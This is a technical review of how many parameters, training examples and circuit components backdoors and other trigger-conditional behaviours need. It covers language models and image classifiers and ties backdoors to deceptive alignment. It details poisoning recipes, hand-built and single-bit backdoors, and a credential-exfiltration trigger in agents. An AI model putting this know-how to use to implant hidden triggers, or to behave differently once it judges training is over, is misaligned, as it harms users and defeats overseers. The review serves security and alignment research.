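# The measured cost of backdoors and other trigger-conditional behaviour in neural networks

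## What a trigger-conditional policy is and how its cost can be counted

A trigger-conditional policy is a learned behaviour that changes according to whether a particular feature, the trigger, is present in the input. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule that maps situations to actions. Here the situations are the inputs to a neural network, usually a language model. Someone who wants a network to misbehave on cue can plant such a policy, called a backdoor, by choosing a trigger and adding suitable examples to the training data. Most research on backdoors belongs to computer security, because a model with a well-made backdoor passes ordinary tests. The same experiments also bear on how much more a network needs in order to behave in a special way on cue than to behave that way all the time.

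In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model. The trained model answered most questions in German if the user's message contained the name Michael, and in English if it contained another name or no name. The name is the trigger, and answering in German only when it appears is a conditional policy. The corresponding unconditional policy is to answer everyone in German. The conditional model's complexity cost is whatever it needs beyond a stated baseline, such as the always-German model.

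A trigger can be a date, a file path or a whole subject, as well as a name. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained agents (models that issue commands on a computer) to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used file paths containing the word "anthropic", which an agent on Anthropic's machines would encounter without further action by the attacker. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when it was told of a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues call misconduct that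 needs such a cue conditional misalignment, and misconduct that needs none unconditional misalignment.

The cost of a trigger condition matters outside security because of a worry that a model nobody has sabotaged might behave well in training in order to be free to behave otherwise later. Researchers call this possibility deceptive alignment or scheming. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, by ARC, a research group that works on the theory of alignment, treats such a model as a special kind of backdoored model, in which clues that training is over act as the trigger and ordinary training replaces the attacker. Some arguments about whether training would produce schemers depend on this cost, since a process that favours simpler models should penalise a goal with a condition attached. ARC notes that many such biases might instead favour deceptive alignment, if goal-directed reasoning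 is deeper and more general than the alternatives. How much weight the penalty deserves depends on its size.

### The parts of a model and the stages of its training

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and Qwen3-8B has about eight billion of them. The network is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a block of neurons called an MLP. For each position in the text, an attention head computes how much to attend to each earlier position and carries information forward accordingly. If the trigger is the word "Michael", it may act through a head that attends strongly to that word. A trigger can also be a writing style or a sentence structure. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025)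 reports that attention then has no particular token to concentrate on, which weakens defences that remove suspicious heads.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict a huge body of text; Hu and colleagues used 100 billion tokens. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, more selective set, such as conversations that show how an assistant should reply. Developers usually follow this with rounds of training on preferences and rewards. Poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the behaviour to be implanted, can enter at any stage. Clean examples lack the implanted behaviour.

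Many of the experiments fine-tune a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay frozen. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) gives the arithmetic. Where the original network multiplies by a matrix W, the adapted one multiplies by W + (a/r)BA. B has r columns, A has r rows, and a is a fixed scale. The rank r limits how much the adapter can change, and adapting a d_in by d_out matrix adds r(d_in + d_out) parameters. A rank-1 adapter adds 8,192 parameters to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights.

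### Attack success and false triggers

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the implanted behaviour appears. The false trigger rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which it appears. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a four-billion-parameter version of their agent and measured an attack success rate of 99.6% and a false trigger rate of 0.3%, each on 1,000 requests.

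A cost figure should come with the rates of the behaviour both with and without the trigger, because a model that speaks German to everyone also speaks it to Michael. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits. They added a white patch to pictures of the digits 0 to 4, labelled those pictures 7, and supplied no unpatched pictures of the same digits. The network learned to label nearly every patched 0 to 4 as a 7, but it also gave that label to 83.5% of the unpatched ones. So attaching a trigger to the training data does not guarantee a conditional policy. The same thing happens in language models. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 6,000 conversations of risky financial advice, all with a trigger in the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The resulting misconduct depended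 only weakly on the trigger.

Papers use different terms and different criteria for success, so their rates are hard to compare, and any cost they report depends on the criterion used. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), "clean accuracy" means the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly, about 0.88 for the models there. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) use the same phrase for the share of untriggered outputs in which the model keeps to its original language, which is one minus the false trigger rate. They also report near-trigger accuracy, measured on phrases that resemble the trigger. Hu and colleagues let the model try each prompt 32 times and count a success if the malicious command appears at least once, because an attacker gets many attempts. If each try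 had an independent 7% chance of success, this measure would be about 90%. Pallakonda and colleagues score one answer per request and count a backdoor as installed once the rate reaches 90%.

### Four units of cost

The most direct way to count the cost is in parameters, by finding how small a change to the weights is enough to produce the behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained adapters of rank 1, 4, 8, 16 and 64 on Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model with about four billion parameters, and the model answered Michael in German at every rank. The best rate in each run, averaged over three runs per rank, was between 83.3% and 94.0%. Rank 1 is the lowest possible rank, so this result gives only an upper bound, and a much smaller change may be enough. The result also shows only that a change this small can encode the behaviour, which can still be hard for a given training method to find. When the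 experimenters replaced AdamW, the usual training algorithm, with plain stochastic gradient descent, the model never answered in German at any of three learning rates, though they acknowledge that those runs may have been too short.

A circuit is the subset of a network responsible for some behaviour, and its size can be counted in heads or connections. Researchers find circuits mostly by ablation: they delete or replace a component's output and see how the answer changes. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, did this for models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. They ran the model on a fake phrase, replaced one head's output with its average output from runs with the real phrase, and measured how much more likely the first word of the foreign continuation became. They ranked the heads by this effect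 and kept the top ten, because at most ten stood out.

The experimenters compared these ten heads with the ten that matter most when the preceding text really is in the other language. The overlap, as a fraction of all the distinct heads in the two sets, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. This gives a count of ten heads for the trigger if every head that carries it is included, or four to seven if heads that already handle language are left out. Neither number strictly measures size, because the experimenters fixed the length of the list.

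The count also depends on how components are removed, even when the network is the same. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this on a tiny network whose workings are known because it was compiled from a program. One connection in it carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero destroys the positions and breaks the network, so it counts as part of the circuit, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so it is left out. Counting heads also differs from counting parameters. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that a component can matter when an experimenter intervenes on its activity without holding the ability in its own weights, because it may only be passing on something computed earlier.

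Security researchers favour counting training examples, since an attacker has to supply them. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger. An example count measures how easily a model learns a behaviour under one training recipe, and it changes with the rest of the data. Clarke and colleagues got no German from Qwen3-8B after training it on 5,000 poisoned examples, but when they added 100,000 clean examples to the same 5,000, the model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time. Their poisoned examples contain no German, only lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German. A comparison between these 5,000 examples and the 250 gibberish documents therefore reflects the difference in teaching method as much as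 the difference in behaviour.

Theorists prefer to measure a behaviour by its description length, the number of bits needed to specify it under an agreed code. For example, a code could describe small changes to a model that already speaks a hundred languages. Naming one of the languages takes about 7 bits, so "always answer in German" takes about 7. Naming one trigger out of a million possible strings takes about 20 more, so "answer Michael in German" takes about 27 bits measured from the unmodified model. Measured from the always-German model, it takes about 20, which is the number of bits the condition adds. No network contains such a code book, and a different code would give different numbers. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) shows one way to get bits from an actual network, which is to estimate its local volume, the share of parameter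 space around it in which behaviour stays nearly the same. A smaller share means more bits.

The number of bits an adapter stores per parameter varies. Tan and colleagues measured it by training adapters to memorise sequences of random tokens, where every bit saved in predicting a sequence must be a bit stored about it. LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter on a small base model, and three adapters of about 37,000 parameters stored between 2.03 and 3.06, depending on which matrices they modified. The measurements also suggest that even a rank-1 adapter can store far more than a rule about one name and one language needs. A rank-1 adapter across all the linear layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model much smaller than Gemma-3-4b-it, has 550,000 parameters and stored 2.22 bits in each, or about 1.2 million bits.

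### The same behaviour, with and without the condition

Suppose an experimenter wants to measure how much larger an adapter, or how many more training examples, a model needs to learn to answer in German only for Michael rather than for everyone. She needs two sets of training runs from the same starting model. In one set she trains the model to answer only Michael in German, and in the other she trains it to answer everyone in German. In each set she shrinks the adapter, or cuts the number of examples, until the model fails to learn the behaviour. She then subtracts the smallest adapter size or number of examples that worked in the always-German runs from the smallest that worked in the Michael-only runs.

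Clarke and colleagues come close to this design in an experiment with risky financial advice, a kind of training data that makes a model misbehave well beyond finance. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 6,000 such examples. Models trained without a trigger gave misaligned answers 54.0% of the time when the prompt had no system message. Other models, trained on the same examples under the system message "You are a malicious, evil assistant", gave misaligned answers 53.4% of the time with that message and 11.3% without it. With this many examples, adding the condition did not visibly weaken the behaviour when the trigger was present. But the trigger here describes the behaviour, so the model had little arbitrary association to learn. Also, 6,000 examples is probably far more than the behaviour needs, since 200 were enough for a rate of at least 44.0% with the trigger in training. The experiment could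 therefore easily miss a difference in the minimum number of examples needed.

Adding clean examples reversed the comparison. In runs with a higher learning rate, the experimenters mixed 1,500 risky examples with 30,000 ordinary instruction-answer pairs. The misconduct rate on triggered prompts was 49.4% to 54.2% when the risky examples carried the trigger, and 3.4% to 6.4% when they did not, about the same as the untouched model's 4.8%. The conditional policy therefore needed fewer poisoned examples, presumably because the ordinary data pushed against misconduct on every prompt that lacked the trigger. A matched control must therefore use the same clean data too, since the amount of it may change which policy needs fewer poisoned examples.

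Many backdoor studies lack such a control because they set out to answer a different question. Hu and colleagues compare their poisoned models with unpoisoned ones, and prompts that contain the trigger with prompts that don't. Souly and colleagues compare triggered outputs with untriggered ones. Pallakonda and colleagues train a second agent on only the clean half of their data. These comparisons establish that the poison caused the behaviour and that the trigger controls it, which is what a security researcher wants to know. They don't measure how much extra training data the condition itself requires. The figure of 250 documents covers both the behaviour and its trigger, starting from a model that has neither.

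## Backdoors built by hand: how few parameters are enough

Someone who builds a backdoor by setting a network's weights by hand knows which weights detect the trigger and which produce the behaviour, and can count them. When training creates the backdoor, nobody knows this in advance. Two groups published hand-built backdoors in 2021, both in image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Later attacks need smaller changes, but these two constructions still give useful upper bounds on the number of parameters that a simple conditional policy needs. In nearly all of this work, the network classifies ordinary pictures as before but assigns any picture that carries the trigger, typically a small patch of pixels, to one class chosen beforehand.

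### Logic in a single neuron

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. In many networks it then replaces a negative total with zero, a step known as ReLU. With two inputs its output is max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that the choice of weights and bias can turn one such neuron into a logic gate for inputs that are either 0 or 1. A neuron with a single input, a weight of −1 and a bias of 1 computes NOT, since it outputs 1 for an input of 0, and 0 for an input of 1. For AND, take two weights of 1 and a bias of −1:

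| x₁ | x₂ | Weighted sum | Sum plus bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The gate has three parameters. Any bias between −2 and −1 would also work, with a smaller output in the last row. Hong and colleagues' formula puts the bias slightly above −1, which would let the neuron respond weakly to one input alone, so the small offset appears to have the wrong sign. Changing the bias to 0 turns the same neuron into OR, with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2.

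These gates can be combined into any true-or-false rule about binary inputs, so a network with spare neurons can in principle hold any trigger of that kind. Hong and colleagues build a backdoor that responds when x₁ is off and x₂ is on. They use one neuron for NOT and a second for AND, which takes six parameters, including the weight that passes the result to the chosen class. A single neuron is enough, because with a weight of −1 on x₁, a weight of 1 on x₂ and a bias of 0, its output is positive only when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1.

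The same arithmetic works for a patch of pixels. In a picture of only black (0) and white (1) pixels, a neuron with sixteen weights of 1 and a bias of −15 outputs 1 when a particular four-by-four square is all white, and 0 otherwise. That takes 17 parameters, plus one to raise the score of the chosen class. This is harder with real pictures, because pixel values are graded and the trigger may appear by accident. In one set of house-number photographs, the corner was often white already, so the experimenters used a blue square instead of a white one.

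Hong and colleagues put their backdoors into trained networks, where most neurons were already in use. In each layer they picked the 3% to 10% of neurons that responded most differently to pictures with and without the trigger, and changed their weights until the two sets of responses hardly overlapped. In their smallest network, which has a hidden layer of 32 neurons, that is one to three neurons. Across four datasets the attack success rate was at least 96%, and accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. They designed much of the procedure to help the backdoor survive further training and escape detection, and did not try to find the smallest change that would work.

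### A path one channel wide

The other construction needs far less of the network. A convolutional network processes a picture in layers, each of which slides small filters over the output of the layer before to produce a stack of grids called channels. VGG-16, a large, older design, has between 64 and 512 channels in each of its thirteen convolutional layers. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) replaced one channel in every layer with a tiny network, which formed a path one channel wide from the picture to the final scores. They had trained this network separately to output about 0 for ordinary pictures and about 20 for pictures with the trigger. They also cut its connections to the neighbouring channels, so that its output affected only the score of the chosen class.

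Qi and colleagues report that the detector takes up less than 0.05% of VGG-16's capacity. With the standard three-by-three filters, it has 135 weights, leaving out biases, with 27 in the first layer to read the picture's three colours and 9 in each of the twelve later convolutional layers. A rank-1 adapter on a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about sixty times as many. Inserting the detector changes far more than 135 weights, however, because isolating it means setting every connection between it and its neighbouring channels to zero. In the same layout, that is roughly 70,000 weights, or about half a percent of the 15 million in the version of VGG-16 for small pictures.

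Qi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The CIFAR-10 figures below are medians over ten separately trained networks of each design, and the ImageNet figures are medians over ten randomly chosen paths in one published network.

| Network | Pictures | Attack success rate | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
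| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 0.24 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | 99.66% | 0.64 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 99.74% | 3.45 |
| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | 99.65% | 9.37 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.92% | 1.28 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 100.00% | 5.68 |
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | 99.91% | 13.56 |

The success rate hardly varies, but the accuracy lost depends heavily on how many channels the network has to spare. Medians also hide some bad cases, such as one of the ten ResNet-110 networks, which fell from 93.33% accuracy to 27.88% although its backdoor worked as well as the others. Qi and colleagues trace the losses to two causes: the network loses a channel that it was using, and the detector sometimes responds to ordinary pictures. Only the second has to do with the trigger condition, since the first comes from overwriting a channel chosen without regard to what it did.

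### What the detector adds

After the replacement, the score of the chosen class for a picture x is approximately D(x) + F(x), where D(x) is the detector's output and F(x) is the score the original network would have given. An unconditional version, which puts every picture in the chosen class, would replace D(x) with a large constant c. The final layer of a classifier usually has a bias for each class, so this version requires changing only one number. Qi and colleagues adjusted that bias while calibrating their detectors, and found that raising it increased the success rate and could reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures.

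The conditional and unconditional policies therefore add the same bonus to the class score, but only the conditional policy makes it depend on the picture. This requires a detector with about 135 weights, whereas the whole unconditional policy is one number. This comparison follows from the construction and was not measured in an experiment. The ratio is large in large part because the behaviour is so simple. If the behaviour were to answer in German, both policies would need the parameters that produce German, and a detector of the same size would be a small addition.

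Adding a detector can take even fewer parameter changes when the network already has a feature that can serve as one. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, implanted backdoors in image classifiers, including a vision transformer, by changing one bit of one weight. The backdoors succeeded 99.6% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by an average of 0.06 points. The unconditional policy also needs at least one changed weight, so by this count the condition requires no extra changes. The result depends on choosing the weight first and then computing a trigger that strongly excites the feature feeding into it, so that a feature the network had learned for other purposes serves as the detector. Hong and colleagues also adjusted the trigger to suit the network in several of their convolutional models. When an attacker has to use a given trigger, or a training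 process cannot choose one, the network may not have a suitable feature.

The number of changed parameters also doesn't show how far each one moves. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) prove a lower bound on that distance. Let γ be the margin by which the correct class outscores its nearest rival on some image, and let L be a limit on how fast the scores can change as the weights move. Any weight change that alters the predicted class must then have a length of at least γ/(√2·L), where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing one weight can be enough if it moves far. But the bound doesn't constrain the network's behaviour on other images, so it applies equally to a network that misclassifies everything and to one that misclassifies only when a trigger is present. It therefore gives no minimum for the extra weight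 change needed to make the errors depend on a trigger.

### Why a pixel patch is a cheap trigger

A fixed patch is about the easiest trigger for a network to detect, because it looks the same in every picture and a single filter with the same pattern responds strongly to it. Harder triggers reduced accuracy more. Qi and colleagues tried an Instagram-style filter that changes the colours and sharpness of the whole picture. Even after they widened the path to three channels, the detector could not reliably tell filtered pictures from ordinary ones. In VGG-16 on ImageNet, the fixed patch had given 99.91% success at 72.63% accuracy. With the Instagram-style filter, a success rate of 92.36% came with a fall in accuracy from 73.36% to 63.01%. A setting that kept accuracy at 68.46% reduced success to 58.60%.

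They also built a detector, two channels wide, for a printed or displayed trigger that a camera might see from different angles, at different sizes and in different light. It worked on 85.81% of simulated pictures and on 21 of 28 real photographs, and accuracy fell to 67.17%. A trigger such as a topic of conversation, or a set of clues that training is over, presumably varies more in appearance than either of these. But a large language model may already compute a feature for such a trigger, in which case the relevant comparison is the single changed weight.

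The number of parameters a backdoor needs also depends on the network's design. In *DF-LoGiT*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers, which process pictures with attention layers much like those in language models. They first tried an existing method that builds a path of single neurons through a convolutional network. In the transformer the attack never succeeded, and accuracy fell to 2.12%. Attention mixes information from all parts of the picture at every layer, which disperses the trigger's signal before the network can use it. Shen and colleagues therefore reserved one coordinate of the vector that determines the network's answer, and changed weights in each intermediate layer so that nothing would overwrite it. In this design, a conditional policy needs parameters to carry the trigger's signal through the network as well as to detect it.

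They also built a backdoor with a more complicated condition, triggered by any two of three patches. A separate attention head detects each patch, and one additional neuron combines the results. A ReLU neuron with three weights of 1 and a bias of −1 would do this, because it outputs 0 for no patch or one patch, 1 for two patches and 2 for three. (Their networks use a smoother function than ReLU, so the actual numbers differ.) The success rate averaged 98.72% on pictures with two or three patches, and the networks put pictures with exactly one patch in the chosen class only 0.26% of the time.

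### What can exist and what training finds

All these constructions show that a conditional policy can be built with few parameters. They don't show whether training would find that policy, or be more likely to produce it than others that fit the same data. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (2020) distinguishes what a network can approximate from what gradient descent finds. It shows that a carefully handcrafted extension to a network can guide gradient descent to the desired weights, so when gradient descent fails to find them, the network may be as much the reason as the method.

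Qi and colleagues trained their detectors, which is some evidence that gradient descent can find very small ones. But they trained each detector alone, with no other task, and had to tune the procedure separately for each architecture. One detector, for MobileNet-V2 on ImageNet, separated triggered from ordinary pictures by less than 0.1 instead of the intended 20, so they scaled its output to make up the difference. A large network that learns from a mixture of clean and poisoned examples differs from these detectors because it can spread the detection over all its weights.

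Poisoning does seem to spread trigger detection over several neurons. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) examined image classifiers backdoored through poisoned data and found no single neuron whose activity cleanly separated triggered from ordinary pictures, as a hand-built gate does by design. Poisoning can also produce a looser condition than intended, so that other patterns set off the backdoor. Hong and colleagues searched for such patterns and stamped them onto test pictures. In fully connected networks, the patterns recovered from poisoned models worked on 44% to 97% of the pictures. Those from hand-built models worked on 13% to 19%, not far above the roughly 10% that an unmodified ten-class network would put in any given class. The difference was smaller in convolutional networks and nearly absent in the one for CIFAR-10. Where training does produce a looser condition,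 the size of an exact hand-built detector may even overestimate how many parameters the trained version needs.

On CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues built a backdoor by hand that reached a 100% success rate with 50 pictures, which they used only to see how the neurons responded. Poisoning needed at least 1,000 training pictures to do comparably well.

Experiments on small networks whose best solution is known in advance give mixed evidence on whether training finds a solution that exists. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022), a network failed to reach an optimal solution worked out by hand across a whole range of settings, despite heavy tuning, unless training began very close to it. Outside that range the network succeeded without help, but after a slight change to the architecture it failed at every setting. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) reports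 585 runs on tasks where theory specifies which solutions a network can represent. Training found the solution in 74 of the 75 runs where one existed, and longer training resolved the exception. It found none in the 510 runs where, according to the theory, none existed. However, this model is simple enough to solve exactly, and each network learned only one task, with no ordinary behaviour to preserve alongside a triggered one.

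## Where trained backdoors sit inside language models

Researchers have to find the parts of a trained backdoor by experiment, and their count depends on whether they include only the parts that recognise the trigger or also those that produce the behaviour. A model that always shows the behaviour also needs the parts that produce it, so the condition adds only the parts that recognise the trigger and pass that signal on.

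### How researchers test a component

A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. In the eight-billion-parameter model that several of these studies use, this vector has 4,096 coordinates. Every attention head and MLP reads the vector and adds its output to it, so experimenters can overwrite one component's contribution and let the rest of the model run as usual.

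In an ablation, experimenters might replace a component's output with its average over ordinary prompts and see whether the trigger still works. In activation patching, they often do the reverse. They corrupt the trigger, restore one component's output from a run with the intact trigger, and measure how much of the behaviour returns.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) did this with Gaperon-8B in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. The model belongs to the family of French-English models that Lasnier and colleagues studied, whose developers planted the triggers during pretraining. The trigger for French is a nine-token Latin phrase. They scored each run by subtracting the average score of a set of English tokens from that of a set of French tokens. The median was 5.5 with the trigger and about −0.9 after they overwrote the trigger with random noise.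 If restoring one head raised the score from −0.9 to −0.7, it would recover 0.2 of the 6.4 gap, or about 3%.

These percentages don't add up the way parameter counts do. If two heads each carry the whole trigger signal, removing either one changes nothing, so each appears to have no effect. If the model needs both heads, removing either one destroys the behaviour, so each appears to account for all of it. The percentages also depend on what replaces the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues restored the vector at the trigger's last token in layer 3 and recovered 1% of the effect when they had replaced the trigger with noise, but 47% when they had replaced it with common English words. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

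Steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream on prompts without the trigger. If the model then shows the behaviour, that vector is enough to cause it. A model steered on every prompt has a crude unconditional policy, since the behaviour doesn't depend on anything in the prompt to trigger it.

Attribution estimates the effect of an ablation with little compute. Researchers multiply a component's activity by the gradient of the output score, which is the rate at which the score would change if that activity changed slightly. The estimate is good for small changes but can be badly wrong about removing a component. Researchers can also freeze part of a network during poisoning and see whether a backdoor still forms. Freezing tests which parts of the network training can put a backdoor in, while ablation locates a backdoor that has already formed.

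### Early MLPs in GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, used most of these methods on GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters in 24 layers. They fine-tuned the model on book text in which 3% of the samples contained a three-word phrase followed by a toxic sentence. They measured attack success rate as the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to the output. The rate was 0.29 with the phrase and 0.03 without it, so this was a weak backdoor by current standards.

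Replacing the output of a single MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 with its average lowered the rate to between 0.13 and 0.19. Doing the same to a whole attention layer after the first left it at 0.23 or higher. Ablating either the attention or the MLP in layer 1 made the text incoherent, and ablating anything after layer 8 had little effect. When Lamparth and Reuel ablated the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together, the rate fell to 0.12, hardly lower than the 0.13 for layer 3 alone. The two MLPs seem to have overlapping functions, and much of the backdoor remains when both are ablated.

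Lamparth and Reuel then replaced each of these two MLPs with a rank-2 matrix built from directions along which the MLP's output varied most. Each matrix takes about 2,000 numbers to specify, while the MLP it replaces has more than eight million weights. With these matrices, the rate rose from 0.12 to 0.19, recovering about two fifths of what the ablation had removed. But when they inserted such matrices into a GPT-2 that had not been trained on poisoned data, the rate reached only 0.03, or 0.06 when they also altered the vectors for the trigger's tokens. The matrices apparently relied on changes that poisoning had made elsewhere in the network.

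The freezing experiments fit poorly with the ablations. Freezing a single MLP during poisoning, in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22, held the rate to between 0.12 and 0.14, yet three of those layers are in the part of the network that appeared unimportant in the ablations. An ablation result therefore describes one finished network, and training may be able to produce the same behaviour using other parts, or may need capacity in several parts at once.

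### Detecting the trigger and producing French

Gaperon-8B has a much stronger backdoor, with a success rate of 98.9%. Kulumba and colleagues traced it through three stages. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the trigger's tokens into the vector at its last token. They tested all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time, and none recovered more than about 3% of the effect. The top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. When they scrambled the trigger's nine tokens, each of these heads had almost no effect.

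The detector responds to more than the exact three-word phrase that the developers planted. Five of the six possible word orders worked at least 96% of the time, while the complete reversal worked 69.8% of the time. Breaking up the words themselves mostly stopped it from working, and only 12% of the scrambled prompts favoured French. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads recognise each word separately and add up the results, in which case the order would hardly matter.

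After layer 7, the signal travels in the vector at that one position. Overwriting the vector at any single layer with its value from a run on ordinary words removed about 95% of the French signal, so the position is a bottleneck. It is a poor measure of the backdoor's size, however, because the model also uses it to predict the next word, and corrupting it can produce nonsense. In the last layer, an MLP turns the signal into French words. Restoring that MLP's output alone recovered 62% of the effect, far more than restoring any attention head.

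Ranking the backdoor's parts by effect would therefore put the last MLP first, although it contributes to French in general and not to recognising the Latin phrase. The same problem affects the list of ten trigger heads from Lasnier and colleagues. In the 8B model, the three heads that stood out both for the French trigger and for ordinary French text are in layers 27 and 30 out of 32. These are far later than the layers where the model recognises the phrase, which Lasnier and colleagues located within the first 7.5% to 25% at all three model sizes. The list of ten heads from their search and the list of ten from layers 3 to 6 largely cover different things, and neither covers the full circuit.

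In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for units smaller than an attention head by training sparse autoencoders. These networks learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and represent each activation as a sum of very few of them. At layer 15 of the 8B model, features in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream separated triggered prompts almost perfectly from controls, which were ordinary pretraining text and requests to translate into the target language.

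Most of these features were useless for controlling the behaviour. Removing the attention and MLP features lowered the rate of language switching by at most 0.04. Removing ten candidate features from the residual stream lowered the French rate from 0.82 to 0.03 and the German rate from 0.92 to zero. Removing only the most effective of the ten lowered the French rate by 0.67 and the German rate by 0.90. So at that depth, nearly all of the trigger's influence passes through roughly one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space.

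Antoun and colleagues needed to know the trigger to find that direction so cleanly, because they had enriched the autoencoder's training text until about 1% of the examples contained one. With the original mixture, where 0.02% of examples contained a trigger, the largest reductions at layer 15 were 0.38 for French and 0.05 for German.

Attribution scores were misleading in the last layer. Three features there ranked among the twenty most influential on 92%, 92% and 68% of the test prompts. But removing all three raised the French rate from 0.71 to 0.77, and adding any of them to ordinary prompts produced French at most 3% of the time. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a choice the model has already made. Selecting the backdoor's components by attribution score would have included them.

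### French and German without the trigger

The steering results come closest to an unconditional policy. Adding one feature at layer 15 made Gaperon-8B continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French. The same search failed for German. Removing the trigger feature stopped the German continuations, but adding it to ordinary prompts produced none. Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is harder to induce because it made up less than 1% of the training text.

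Another of their results counts against that explanation. They trained autoencoders on text from which they had removed every trigger. At layer 15, one feature from these autoencoders switched the model's output to German on 93% of ordinary prompts, and another switched it to French on 91%. The model could evidently produce German with the right intervention, so the trigger's direction seems to be a signal that later layers convert into German only when other conditions hold.

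These experiments give a rough size for the unconditional policy in a model that has already learned the language. The policy is one fixed vector of 4,096 numbers, added at one layer on every prompt. The conditional policy needs a similar addition, plus the early heads that detect the Latin words and make the addition only after them. Nobody has measured how many of those heads' parameters are used for the trigger, since the same heads presumably do other work on ordinary text.

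### How much one head can matter

Other studies have reported far larger effects for single heads than the 3% in Gaperon. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), Lin, Yu and colleagues poisoned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct so that the phrase "Current year 2024" made its answers begin with "Aha". They ablated a head by spreading its attention evenly over all the earlier tokens. They then trained two more backdoors into the same model and repeated the test on the original trigger.

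Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, studied a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that reasons by feeding its hidden vector back to itself as input three times before answering, rather than by writing out its steps. The backdoor flips the model's answers to true-or-false logic puzzles when the token "cf" appears. Parekh reports that the largest effect of any attention head in this model was 0.03, compared with 0.90 for a backdoor in an ordinary language model, which Parekh credits to *Backdoor Attribution* by Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025).

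| Study | Model | Heads ablated | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, one backdoor | one, in the most sensitive layer | 40.19% on average (39.8% to 43.2%) |
| Lin and colleagues | the same model after two more backdoors | one, in the most sensitive layer | 93.59% on average (72.4% to 99.2%) |
| Parekh | GPT-2, hidden reasoning | the most important one of 144 | 3 points |
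| Parekh | GPT-2, hidden reasoning | five of 144 | 9 points |
| Parekh | GPT-2, hidden reasoning | ten of 144 | 37 points |

Yu and colleagues appear to have reached 0.90 by removing about 3% of a model's heads together, so the contrast between 0.03 and 0.90 is not a comparison of single heads. In Parekh's network, 3% would be four heads, and removing three or five heads lowered success by 8 or 9 points. The gap is still large on this fairer comparison, at roughly 0.09 against 0.90, though the models, triggers and methods of ranking heads all differ.

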